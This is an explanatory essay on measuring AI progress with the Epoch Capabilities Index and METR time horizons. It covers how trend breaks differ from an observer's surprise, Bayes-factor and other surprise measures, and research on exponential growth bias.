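# Whose surprise counts as evidence that an AI progress trend has broken

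## AI trend lines and the people who watch them

Researchers track progress in AI by giving successive models the same tests and plotting the results against release dates. The points line up well enough that people fit a curve to them, called a trend, and use it to predict how models that nobody has built yet will score.

New models still astonish people. In October 2025 the well-known programmer Andrej Karpathy dismissed AI agents, models that carry out multi-step tasks on a computer by themselves, as "slop". Two months later, after trying some newer ones, he wrote of an "alien tool" and an earthquake in his profession. The podcast host Rob Wiblin recounts this reversal in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* and adds that tens of thousands of other programmers had a similar experience that December after trying Claude Opus 4.5, a model from the company Anthropic. Yet a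 broad index of test scores rose during those months at the same rate as it had since September 2024. Earlier in 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 had been right on the existing trend, and the public considered it a failure.

When people call an AI release astonishing, progress may have sped up, or they may not have been following the trend. Telling these apart requires measuring progress and knowing roughly what each observer expected beforehand.

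### How the measurements work

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, such as several thousand school math problems or a list of software bugs to fix, with a rule for scoring the answers. Each benchmark is useful for only a limited time, because its scores barely distinguish one model from another while models fail nearly every task or once they pass nearly all of them.

The research organisation Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*, puts scores from 41 benchmarks on a single scale. Overlap makes this possible. If models A and B both took an old test, and B and C both took a newer one, then B's two scores indicate how much harder the newer test is, and A and C become comparable even though they never sat the same paper. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, worked out the method, which resembles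 the statistics that examiners use for pupils who took different exams. Each model has a capability $C$, each benchmark has a difficulty $D$ and a slope $\alpha$, and

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha (C-D)}}$$

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, and the benchmark's slope determines how steeply scores rise around that point. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. On WeirdML, with a slope of 0.08, a model at 140 should score 39% and a model at 150 should score 59%. On ARC-AGI, with a slope of 0.21, the same two models should score 25% and 72%. Someone who watched only ARC-AGI would see a sudden jump in scores from an ordinary ten-point gain on the index.

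Epoch AI estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together from the observed scores. It then fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between models are meaningful. Every other model gets a 90% interval. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so any steady rise in ECI scores over time comes from the test results, not from an assumption in the method.

The index has weaknesses. Developers can train towards popular benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges, and some ability profiles do not fit on one scale. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* points out that most people solve abstract visual puzzles almost perfectly but do little better than chance on specialist science questions, while many models show the opposite pattern.

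The other much-watched measure has a more tangible unit, the time a task takes a person. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, timed skilled people on a range of tasks and gave AI agents the same ones. For each agent, they fitted a curve of success rate against human completion time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of around 110 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the time horizon of the best models had a doubling time of about seven months over the period from 2019.

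People often misread these figures. A two-hour time horizon describes how long tasks take a human, and the agent usually finishes much faster. The agent's success rate also varies among two-hour tasks rather than being 50% on each. METR, the nonprofit behind the measure, gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that the human timings come from people new to the code, so it is fairer to compare the agent with a recent hire than with the person who maintains the code.

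The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the answers, whereas everyday work is messier. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that at an 80% success rate, time horizons inferred from ECI scores are 33 times as long as those OpenAI observed in its internal work, and 41 times as long as Google's. This gap is a problem for anyone forecasting job automation from the chart. It also matters for judging whether a trend has broken, because a model can be exactly on trend and still disappoint a manager who tries it on real projects.

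### Why steady doubling makes a straight line

Suppose that the best model's time horizon is one minute and doubles every six months. Eight measurements, half a year apart, run 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128. On an ordinary chart this looks like a flat stretch and then a cliff, since the first step is one minute tall and the last is 64. A logarithmic scale gives every doubling the same height. In logarithms to base 2 the series becomes 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, which is a straight line. In general, if the horizon starts at $H_0$ and doubles every $d$ months, then after $t$ months

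$$\log_2 H = \log_2 H_0 + \frac{t}{d}$$

and a shorter doubling time shows up as a steeper line.

The same arithmetic suggests one way a regular process can astonish people. Six doublings from 1 minute to 64 add 63 minutes, and the next doubling adds 64. Each doubling adds more than all the earlier ones combined, so anyone who judges by raw minutes will see the largest gain on record at every release, even though the pace has not changed.

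Epoch AI designed ECI to be a linear scale, so it needs no such conversion. When the index came out, a gain of 5 points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon, so a steady climb in ECI and a steady doubling of the horizon describe much the same trend.

### What counts as a trend break

A trend break is a lasting departure from the earlier curve. It can be a level jump, where a one-off gain is followed by progress at the old rate, or a slope change, where the rate changes lastingly. It can also be both. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a curve, among those it fits to the data, that allows for a jump and a new slope at the same moment.

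Take the invented series again. It has run 1, 2, 4, 8, and four more measurements come in.

| What happened | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The old trend, exactly | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Ordinary scatter | 14 | 37 | 58 | 140 |
| Single outlier | 32 | 32 | 64 | 128 |
| Level jump | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
| Slope change | 32 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 |

After the level jump, progress runs six months ahead of schedule and stays six months ahead, with the doubling time still at six months. After the slope change the doubling time is three months. In logarithms, the level jump gives a line parallel to the old one and one unit above it, while the slope change gives a line that pulls further away with each measurement. The outlier is one flattering result and the scatter is noise, and neither moves the underlying line. (Breaks can also run downwards; the table would look much the same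 with the gains turned into shortfalls.)

At the fifth measurement, the outlier, the level jump and the slope change all give 32, so nobody could tell them apart at that point. The sixth measurement separates them if it is precise enough, but real measurements often are not. When METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026, its best estimate was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from roughly 5 to 66 hours. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy", according to Understanding AI. With the same proportional uncertainty, a sixth reading of 64 in the invented series would have an interval from about 28 to 350, which is consistent with all three possibilities. So "on trend" has to mean within the error range that the earlier curve predicted, not exactly on the line.

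Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored a record 174 on ECI in November, above the earlier trend for reasoning models (models that work through a problem at length before answering). On its own, a high score like this fits several rows of the table.

Interpretations of a trend can also change as new data arrive. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, the AECI, which it computes partly from internal benchmarks. On that index, Claude Mythos seemed to bring six months of progress in three. By July 2026 there was one more data point, which fit the old pace. Wiblin leaned towards seeing a one-time jump rather than a lasting speed-up, and attributed it to an unusually large new model, but he stressed that the evidence was thin. In November METR found that progress on the AECI over the year to October had been about twice as fast as in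 the year before, which reopened the question of whether the pace had changed.

Another complication is that the tests change. In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and re-estimated 14 models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, mainly because estimates for old models fell and estimates for recent ones rose, though no model had become more capable. The human timings seem to affect the slope less. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) varied the treatment of those timings and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% each time, although a systematic error in them could shift individual horizons by a factor of 2.3.

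Equal multiples of task length may not be equally hard to achieve, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks and found that 30-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than 2-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. A steadily improving line of models would move through the easier range quickly and then appear to slow down.

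METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with the 228-task collection. Its November 2026 update added much longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and the full title also includes the words "are getting harder to measure", referring to those capabilities.

### Three groups of observers

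The general public follows AI through new chatbots, prices, launch events and stories about jobs, and most people never see a capability curve. More of them now have direct experience of AI. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that near-daily use has more than doubled. But people can tell from using a product only whether it has become useful for a particular purpose, and that can happen suddenly while capability rises smoothly. In Wiblin's account of December 2025, for example, models' chance of botching any single step in a long job kept falling as they improved, until handing the job over became quicker than doing it oneself.

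Researchers know their own tasks and methods, which can make them hard to surprise. In METR's November tests, models had to design new evaluations of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor was not surprised that models fall short on open-ended work, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One technical reason to expect this is that the training that has driven recent gains works best where a program can check the answer. Knowledge of methods can also mislead researchers. In 2025 many in the industry thought agents would not become useful without some major advance, such as the ability to keep learning on the job. As far as Wiblin could tell, no such advance came, and the agents became useful anyway.

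Trend-tracking forecasters follow the measured series and publish numbers. On 14 January 2026 the AI analyst Ajeya Cotra forecast what the longest 50% time horizon would be at the end of the year. The long-run pace implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because recent progress might have been faster, Cotra settled on a median of 24 hours, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40. By early March the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already 12 hours, and in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) judged the software forecasts much too conservative. Forecasters who follow the trend can evidently still be surprised. But anyone can measure their error against a dated number, whereas the public and most researchers only report afterwards that they had expected something else.

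The groups overlap. Cotra works at METR and so belongs to two of them. Every researcher is also a member of the public outside their own speciality. Superforecasters, who are generalists with a proven forecasting record across many subjects, also publish numerical forecasts, but they don't necessarily start from the measured series.

Surprise among staff at AI laboratories is harder to interpret, because they use models that outsiders haven't seen. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, cites informal reports from Anthropic employees that internal models speed up their work about twelvefold. Outsiders can check little of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. An employee who sounds alarmed may be reacting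 to a system that the public will first see months later, and may not be surprised when it is released.

### Surprise and trend breaks are different comparisons

An event surprises an observer if it differs from what that observer expected, and it breaks a trend if it departs from the earlier series. These two comparisons have only the event in common, so an event can do either, both or neither.

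| | Progress on trend | Trend break |
|---|---|---|
| **Observer surprised** | The observer's expectation differed from the curve, as with many programmers in December 2025 if ECI is the yardstick | Progress left the curve, and the observer had not expected the result |
| **Observer not surprised** | The observer expected roughly what the curve predicted | The observer saw the break coming, perhaps from inside a laboratory, or did not notice it |

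A forecaster can also be surprised by how slow progress is in a year when it is faster than the historical trend. In August 2025, Ryan Greenblatt wrote in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* that he had thought very fast progress plausible for that year, perhaps reaching an 8-hour time horizon by the summer. By his figures, the doubling time in 2025 was around 135 days, against about 210 historically, so progress was perhaps 50% faster than the long-run rate. It was still much slower than the scenario he had taken seriously, and he revised his views accordingly. A reader who heard only that a well-informed forecaster had found the year underwhelming might have concluded that progress had slowed.

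A report of surprise puts a case in the top row of the table but doesn't establish which column it belongs in. How strongly the report supports a break depends on how often those people are surprised when progress is on trend. If someone is surprised by every release, their surprise is not evidence of a break.

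## When an observer's own surprise is evidence

An observer with a numerical forecast can learn more from a surprise than someone who is astonished by every release. Suppose the forecaster follows an index like ECI, and past models have scattered around its trend line with a standard deviation of 2 points. About two in three have landed within 2 points of the line, and about 19 in 20 within 4. Then a new model lands 5 points above the line.

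What this suggests about the trend depends partly on what a break would look like. The observer has no particular size in mind and assumes a break would shift the line up or down by an amount with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 6 points. After a break, a new score would differ from the old line because of both this shift and ordinary scatter. The two variances add, so the standard deviation of the difference would be $\sqrt{2^2+6^2}$, or about 6.3 points.

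### Measuring the surprise

Neuroscientists who study learning have proposed many ways to measure surprise. *A taxonomy of surprise definitions* (Modirshanechi, Brea and Gerstner, 2022) fits 18 of them into one framework and sorts them into four classes by what they measure. One class measures how unexpected an observation was, another how strongly it suggests that the environment has changed, and a third how far it moved the observer's beliefs. The fourth adjusts for how confident the observer had been.

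Surprisal measures how unexpected an outcome was to an observer. It is $-\log_2 p$, where $p$ is the probability the observer gave to that outcome, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprisal of 1 bit. If the trend is unbroken, the chance of a score within half a point of the new one is roughly 0.9%, a surprisal of about 6.8 bits. That is close to the surprisal of calling seven coin tosses in a row correctly, which is 7 bits.

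Meaningless noise can have very high surprisal. *Salience and Attention in Surprisal-Based Accounts of Language Processing* repeats an example from researchers Itti and Baldi of a television that shows only static. Each frame is one of a huge number of possible pixel patterns, so its surprisal is enormous, but after a moment the viewer learns nothing more by watching.

Itti and Baldi's alternative was Bayesian surprise, the distance between the observer's beliefs before and after seeing the data. In the form that Modirshanechi and colleagues use, it is

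$$\sum_M P(M)\,\log_2\frac{P(M)}{P(M\mid \text{data})}$$

where $M$ runs over the hypotheses that the observer is considering. Itti and Baldi also named a unit, the "wow". As Barto, Mirolli and Baldassarre explain in *Novelty or Surprise?* (2013), one wow corresponds to a twofold change in the probability of a single hypothesis.

Bayesian surprise measures how far beliefs moved but not in which direction, so evidence that a trend is intact can produce a higher figure than evidence that it has broken. If our observer started with a 5% probability of a break, the new score raises it to about 22% (calculated below), for a Bayesian surprise of 0.16 bits. If another observer started at 50% and saw a model score exactly on the trend line, that probability would fall to 24%, for a Bayesian surprise of 0.23 bits.

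To detect a change, the observer has to compare how well "change" and "no change" predicted the result. Liakoni, Modirshanechi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning in Volatile Environments with the Bayes Factor Surprise*, defined a measure that does this:

$$S_{\text{BF}}=\frac{P(\text{result}\mid\text{change})}{P(\text{result}\mid\text{no change})}$$

The likelihood ratio for a change compares how probable an observation is if something has changed with how probable it is if nothing has. One example is a friend who meets you for coffee every day after work and has to take a detour to cross a river. One day a new bridge opens and your friend starts arriving early. You can tell that something has changed without hearing about the bridge, because early arrivals are improbable on the old route and ordinary on a shorter one. An equally improbable late arrival would be just as surprising, but it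 would not suggest a bridge.

Modirshanechi and colleagues prove that Bayes factor surprise depends on the difference between two surprisals, one for each hypothesis. The new score has a surprisal of 6.8 bits if the trend is unbroken and 4.4 bits if it broke. The difference is 2.4 bits, so the Bayes factor surprise is $2^{2.4}$, or about 5.3. They also show that if every result would be equally likely after a change, surprisal and Bayes factor surprise rank results in the same order, so the more unexpected a result was, the more strongly it favours a change. That may be why people often treat the two measures as the same. But even then, a result can be quite unexpected and still favour "no change".

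### From 5% to 22%

Under each hypothesis the score follows a bell curve, and the likelihood ratio is the ratio of the two curves' heights at 5 points above the line. The constant $1/\sqrt{2\pi}$ appears in both and cancels:

$$\frac{\frac{1}{\sqrt{40}}\,e^{-25/80}}{\frac{1}{2}\,e^{-25/8}}\approx\frac{0.116}{0.022}\approx 5.3$$

A prior probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. Multiplying by 5.3 gives odds of 5.3 to 19, or a probability of about 22%.

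Many people find this probability of a break low, but it reflects how rare breaks are. If 50 of 1,000 releases come with a break, about eleven of the 1,000 will land within half a point of the new score, and roughly nine of those will be ordinary models on an unbroken trend. It would therefore be a mistake to put the chance of an unbroken trend at one in 80 just because only about one model in 80 on such a trend lands 5 or more points from the line.

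The table gives the probability of a break after the same 5-point surprise. This probability is sensitive to the prior and extremely sensitive to the scatter.

| Scatter (points) | Likelihood ratio | Prior 1% | Prior 5% | Prior 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 31,000 | 99.7% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 45 | 31% | 70% | 92% |
| 2 | 5.3 | 5% | 22% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.4 | 1.4% | 6.7% | 25% |
| 4 | 0.95 | 1.0% | 4.8% | 19% |

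If the scatter is 2 points, this score makes a break more likely than not only when the observer's prior is above about 16%. If the scatter is 4 points, the same score very slightly lowers the probability of a break. An overconfident observer who believes the scatter is 1 point when it is really 2 will be almost certain of a break, although with a 5% prior the evidence supports a probability of only 22%. The 5% prior is only an illustration, and the actual base rate of breaks has to be estimated from historical data.

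The likelihood ratio of 31,000 is unreliable because it depends on the bell curve being right five standard deviations out. Suppose instead that one measurement in 20 is a fluke, perhaps because the developer trained hard on a few of the tests, and that the extra error in a fluke is as widely spread as the shift from a break. At a scatter of 1 point, the likelihood ratio then falls to about 20, which raises the probability of a break from 5% to about 51%. One score can do little to separate flukes from breaks here, because the two are assumed to be equally common and would look the same when they first appeared.

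The assumed size of a break matters less. Changing it from 6 points to 3 gives a likelihood ratio of 4.8, and changing it to 12 gives 3.4. No bell curve centred on zero gives a ratio above 5.5. Counting only upward breaks nearly doubles the ratio, to 10.4, and would raise the observer's probability of a break from 5% to 35%. This is legitimate only if the whole 5% was assigned to upward breaks. If half of it was assigned to downward breaks, the probability rises only to 22%, as before.

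The observer also has to decide what to forecast next. Liakoni and colleagues show that exact Bayesian updating mixes two forecasts, one that adds the new result to what the observer already believed and one that starts afresh. The weight on starting afresh is

$$\gamma=\frac{mS_{\text{BF}}}{1+mS_{\text{BF}}},\qquad m=\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}$$

where $p_c$ is the prior probability of a change. With $p_c$ at 5% and a ratio of 5.3, $\gamma$ is again 22%. The same surprise therefore counts for more in an environment that changes often. In their model a change wipes out everything learned so far, whereas our observer assumes that a break only shifts the line. If there was a break, the best estimate of the shift is 4.5 points, a little under 5 because some of the gap is probably scatter. Multiplying 4.5 by 22% gives about 1, so the next forecast should rise by 1 point.

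If the next model also lands 5 points above the old line, the probability of a level jump rises to 82%. If it lands on the line, the probability falls back to 5%, almost exactly where it began.

### Rival explanations and felt surprise

The philosopher Paul Horwich proposed in 1982 that an improbable event is surprising if it also casts doubt on the assumptions that made it improbable. This happens when a rival explanation, unlikely beforehand but not negligible, would have made the event likely. For example, ten rolls of a fair die are as likely to give 1642346124 as 5555555555, with a chance of about one in 60 million each. Only the fives are suspicious, because a loaded die would make them likely and 1642346124 has no comparable explanation.

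Baras, in *Why Do Certain States Of Affairs Call Out For Explanation?*, points out that Horwich's proposal conflates an event undermining the existing assumptions with a rival hypothesis predicting the event well. Either can happen without the other. In one of Baras's examples, an event has a 1% chance overall, and a rival hypothesis with a prior of 0.1% gives it a 90% chance. After the event, the original assumptions still have a probability of 91%. Similarly, the hypothesis that a new training method caused sudden AI progress may fit a high score perfectly and still be improbable.

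Schlesinger raised an objection that Harker later developed in *A Surprise for Horwich* (2012). Suppose an infallible oracle certifies beforehand that the die is fair, and it still comes up five on ten rolls in a row. Chance is the only explanation left, yet most people would be more astonished than ever. Baras replies that this objection confuses a feeling with a reason. The roller would certainly feel surprised, but would have no reason to think that anything besides chance caused the fives. I think the reply works and also applies to AI, where a person can be sincerely astonished by progress without that being a reason to look for a break in the trend.

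Baras's own objection to the rival-hypothesis idea is harder to meet. For any sequence, one can invent a magician who controls the die and happens to love that sequence, so the idea needs a restriction on which hypotheses count. If only hypotheses with a reasonable prior count, then Bayes' theorem is enough and the notion of a "striking" event adds nothing. If any hypothesis that comes readily to mind counts, then a demon with a prior of $10^{-100}$ could give us reason to believe that a sequence has an explanation. This is a serious problem for philosophers who want strikingness to be an independent kind of reason. An observer judging a trend can drop the notion, because the prior and the likelihood ratio are all they need.

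In the index example, the counterpart to the magician is a break of exactly 5 points, which someone could propose after seeing the score. That hypothesis has a likelihood ratio of 23, far above the 5.3 for a break of unspecified size, so a 5% prior would rise to 55%. But nobody assigned a 5% probability to a break of exactly 5 points before the model came out.

*What Makes Something Surprising?*, by Baras and Na'aman, asks when the emotion of surprise is fitting. They answer that the fact must matter to the person, who must not have expected it or had good reason to expect it. If you walk past your friends' bicycles outside your building on your birthday and don't realize they are throwing you a party, the party may astonish you, but your surprise is not fitting because you had good reason to expect it. An AI watcher who never looked at the published curve is in a similar position when a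 model's result falls on it.

Baras and Na'aman's second condition is that the fact must matter. If a couple called the Robinsons win the lottery, their friends are surprised, but a stranger is not surprised at all, even though the win was very improbable. Falk found in 1989 that people are more surprised by coincidences that happen to themselves than by the same coincidences happening to others. Baras and Na'aman defend this tendency, which psychologists have called a bias, on the grounds that people's own coincidences usually matter more to them. If they are right, a programmer whose job is at stake may reasonably be more astonished by a new model than a retired colleague who made the same forecast. But the likelihood ratio is the same for both, so the programmer's extra astonishment is not evidence that the trend has broken.

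They also argue that surprise doesn't require low probability. If the Fibonacci numbers are added together with each one shifted a decimal place further than the last (0.01, 0.001, 0.0002, 0.00003, 0.000005 and so on), the total is exactly 1/89. This is necessarily true, but most people find it surprising because they hadn't worked it out. Someone who knows that the time horizon doubles every few months can be surprised for the same reason if they have never calculated what five more doublings would come to.

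### Expecting to be surprised

If a score far from the line is evidence for a break, a score near the line must be evidence against one. In the index example, the boundary between the two is 3.2 points from the line. A score exactly on the line has a likelihood ratio of 0.32 and lowers the probability of a break from 5% to 1.6%. A score 3 points above the line might well surprise the observer, but its likelihood ratio is 0.87, so it also lowers the probability slightly.

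The general rule is what Yudkowsky, in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007), named in his title. He introduces it with Friedrich Spee, a priest who in 1631 described how courts condemned witches. If the accused showed fear in prison, that proved her guilt, and if she showed none, that proved it too. Probability theory forbids this, because

$$P(H)=P(H\mid E)\,P(E)+P(H\mid \text{not }E)\,P(\text{not }E)$$

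An observer's present probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Statisticians have known this since at least 1983, the date of a paper by Goldstein that Bayesian Spectacles' *Geometric Intuition for a Surprising Result* cites. A commentator who reads every impressive release as proof that AI is accelerating, and every dull one as proof that the laboratories are hiding something better, reasons like Spee's judges.

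Before the new model comes out, our observer has about a 7% chance of seeing it land more than 4 points from the line. Learning only that it did would raise the probability of a break to 38%. Learning that it landed closer, which has a 93% chance of happening, would lower the probability to 2.5%. The average of these two probabilities, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is 5%.

The same holds for numerical forecasts. Suppose the trend puts the next model at 150, but the observer privately expects it to come in at 153 on average. Then 153 is the observer's real forecast, and they should raise their published forecast to match it now. Cotra did something like this in January 2026 by setting the median forecast for the time horizon above what the long-run pace implied.

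The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied the rule to fear of AI in the essay *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). When a new model comes out, many people who try it become much more worried. That can be reasonable if they did not expect AI to get so good so soon. But anyone who already expects to be more worried after the next few releases should be more worried today.

This rule only fixes the average, so it is easy to take too far. Suppose the observer expects a score of about 150, with a one-in-ten chance of a sudden 10-point jump. The average is 151. Nine times in ten the model will score slightly below that, and one time in ten it will score far above it. The observer can correctly say that any big surprise will be upward and still have no reason to raise the forecast beyond 151. Likewise, most releases will slightly lower the probability of a break, so a long run of revisions in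 one direction isn't proof of bad reasoning.

People may not make even the 1-point adjustment. Modirshanechi and colleagues cite experiments by Nassar and others in which participants predicted the next number in a series that sometimes changed abruptly. The participants ignored the possibility of a change when predicting the number, but considered it after seeing the number. An observer who does this will find breaks more surprising than their own beliefs warrant.

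### One large miss and many small ones

Suppose that instead of one model landing 5 points above the forecast, eight in a row land 2 points above it. Each miss is within the usual scatter, but if the misses are independent, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. With the same 6-point spread as before, the likelihood ratio for a persistent shift is 6.0, which is slightly stronger evidence than the single 5-point miss. In practice, a run like this will often be weaker evidence, because consecutive models share tests, training methods and sometimes developers, so their errors are not fully independent.

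What a run of misses means also depends on what the forecaster does after each one. Leaving scatter aside, the misses over four releases would look like this:

| What happened | Forecaster keeps the old line | Forecaster restarts the line from the latest score |
|---|---|---|
| One outlier, 5 points high | 5, 0, 0, 0 | 5, −5, 0, 0 |
| Level jump of 5 points | 5, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 0, 0, 0 |
| Slope change of 2 points per release | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 2, 2, 2, 2 |

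As with the invented series earlier, one large miss leaves the cause open. If four scores in a row beat the forecast by the same amount, the assumed slope is too low for a forecaster who restarts from each new score, while the line's level is wrong for one who never moves it. Either forecaster could have predicted the fourth miss, so it shouldn't surprise them, but it is a good reason to change the model.

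A run of misses in the same direction does not show that a trend has broken, because the forecaster's model may have been wrong from the start. Suppose a time horizon doubles at every measurement, from 4 minutes to 8, 16, 32 and 64, and a forecaster always predicts the next value by adding the latest gain to the latest value. After seeing 4 and 8, they predict 12 and get 16, then predict 24 and get 32, then predict 48 and get 64. Their predictions are always too low, and the misses double from 4 to 8 to 16 minutes, even though the trend has not broken. If the forecaster had applied the same method to the logarithm of the time horizon, every miss would have been zero.

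## Public surprise: experiments, polls and reactions to releases

Since the 1970s, psychologists have shown volunteers series that grow exponentially and asked what comes next. The answers are usually far too low, an error researchers call exponential growth bias. When a series doubles at each step, untrained people often predict less accurately than they would by just adding the latest gain to the latest value.

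### How people judge steady growth

Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the classic experiment in 1975. They showed people short series such as 3, 7, 20, 55, 148, with one value per year, and asked for an intuitive estimate of a later value. Each number is about 2.7 times the one before, so after five more years the series should reach about 22,000.

Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* (1977), describe the answers with a simple formula. If the true yearly multiplier is $e^b$, people extrapolate as if it were

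$$\alpha e^{\beta b}$$

where $\beta$ is the share of the growth exponent that they take into account and $\alpha$ is a general willingness to name large numbers. For most people $\beta$ was about 0.20 when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. With $\alpha$ at 1, a person who sees the numbers above multiplies by 1.22 each year instead of 2.7, and arrives at about 400 instead of 22,000. Adding the last gain of 93 five times would have given 613. A person who sees the graph arrives at about 180.

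The 1975 study is not reliable enough to stand by itself. Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, calls it seriously flawed, notes that researchers increasingly cite it, and treats it as an example of experts themselves underestimating exponential dynamics. But other teams have since found the bias in quite different settings.

More data did not improve forecasts of exponential growth in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data points* (Wagenaar and Timmers, 1978), which tested 128 psychology students in Leiden. The students saw three, five or seven numbers covering the same range, from 3 to 148. Forecasts after seven numbers were about a third as high as forecasts after three, probably because people look at the differences between neighbouring values, which shrink as more values fill the same range. If this carries over to AI, a public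 that sees a slightly better model every few weeks may expect less progress than one that sees a much better model every year.

Falling series are easier to extrapolate than rising ones. When Timmers and Wagenaar gave students in Utrecht series that shrank at a constant rate, about a quarter extrapolated correctly, and the typical student took more than half of the exponent into account.

Loans involve the same kind of arithmetic. In a 1983 US survey, people from roughly 4,000 households imagined buying $1,000 of furniture in 12 monthly instalments. They estimated the total they would repay, and then the interest rate that total implied. The most common total was $1,200, which implies an annual rate of about 35%, not the 20% it appears to be, because the borrower owes less every month. In *Fuzzy Math and Red Ink*, an early working paper on this survey, Stango and Zinman found that when the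 repayments implied a rate of 50%, the typical respondent guessed about 30 percentage points too low. In the published study, *Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (2009), they showed that exponential growth bias can explain both this error and people's tendency to underestimate how much their savings will grow. More biased households borrowed more and saved less.

Seeing the annual rate in print helped borrowers. US law requires lenders to disclose it, but an overhaul in 1981 weakened enforcement against finance companies, while banks remained under close supervision. Stango and Zinman (2007), in *Fuzzy Math, Disclosure Regulation and Credit Market Outcomes*, found that more biased households paid 3 to 4 percentage points more on finance-company loans made after the overhaul, but no significant premium on other loans. Disclosure probably didn't make these households better at the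 arithmetic, but it meant they didn't need to do it. A published AI trend line can likewise save readers from having to work out the trend themselves.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of the bias, run with American participants in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their average guesses rose in nearly a straight line, too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and understated the growth by 45.7%. The bias can therefore affect people's estimates of recent growth as well as their forecasts.

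The other two studies tested ways to correct the error. In the second, a three-sentence warning that cases double every three days, and that many people forget this, partly reduced it. In the third, every participant learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then forecast the number 15 days later. One group first made four intermediate guesses, three days apart, and its final forecasts were 173% higher than those of the group that made only the final forecast. Knowing the doubling time was of limited use to people who didn't work through the doublings.

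How researchers state the growth rate also affects people's estimates. Schonger and Sele (2021), in *Intuition and exponential growth*, asked participants about an epidemic that would reach about a million cases. Those who read that cases grew by 26% a day gave a median answer of 15,000. Those who read that cases doubled every three days, which is the same rate, gave a median of 256,000. The share who showed the bias fell from 90% to 67%.

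People can underestimate or overestimate exponential growth depending on the chart they see. *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth* (2021) reports an experiment in which 122 participants badly underestimated growth on ordinary charts and came closer on logarithmic ones. *Is my visualization better than yours?* (Melnik-Leroy and colleagues, 2023) also found underestimates on ordinary charts, but its participants overestimated growth on logarithmic ones. Someone who has seen AI progress only as a steep line on a logarithmic chart could therefore expect too much.

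### Why the surprise keeps coming back

Suppose a time horizon doubles every six months, and an observer accounts for only a fifth of the exponent. They expect each value to be $2^{0.2}$, or about 1.15, times the last. After each release, they look up the true figure and predict the next one from it.

| Latest value (minutes) | Observer's forecast | Next value | Next value ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
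| 4 | 4.6 | 8 | 1.74 |
| 8 | 9.2 | 16 | 1.74 |
| 16 | 18.4 | 32 | 1.74 |
| 32 | 36.8 | 64 | 1.74 |

Every release beats the forecast by the same factor, even though the trend hasn't changed. Correcting the starting point doesn't help, because the error is in the growth rate. People who check less often are more surprised. An observer who sees 4 minutes and looks again two years later expects about 7 minutes and finds 64.

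If the doubling time fell to three months, the same observer would expect 4.6 minutes and get 16, which is 3.5 times the forecast. They would be surprised with or without the break. The two cases differ only in the size of the error, which people don't report when they say "I was amazed."

When Wagenaar and Timmers reviewed experiments in which people extrapolated year by year, they found that people kept using the same low multiplier at every step. Timmers and Wagenaar report that in the 1975 study, experience mainly raised $\alpha$, meaning that experienced people gave larger numbers in general but did not become much more sensitive to how fast a particular series was growing. Lammers and colleagues cite earlier research in which the people who applied linear thinking most consistently were especially sure of their forecasts. Such confidence raises their surprisal when a large gain arrives,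 because a less certain person would have left some probability for it.

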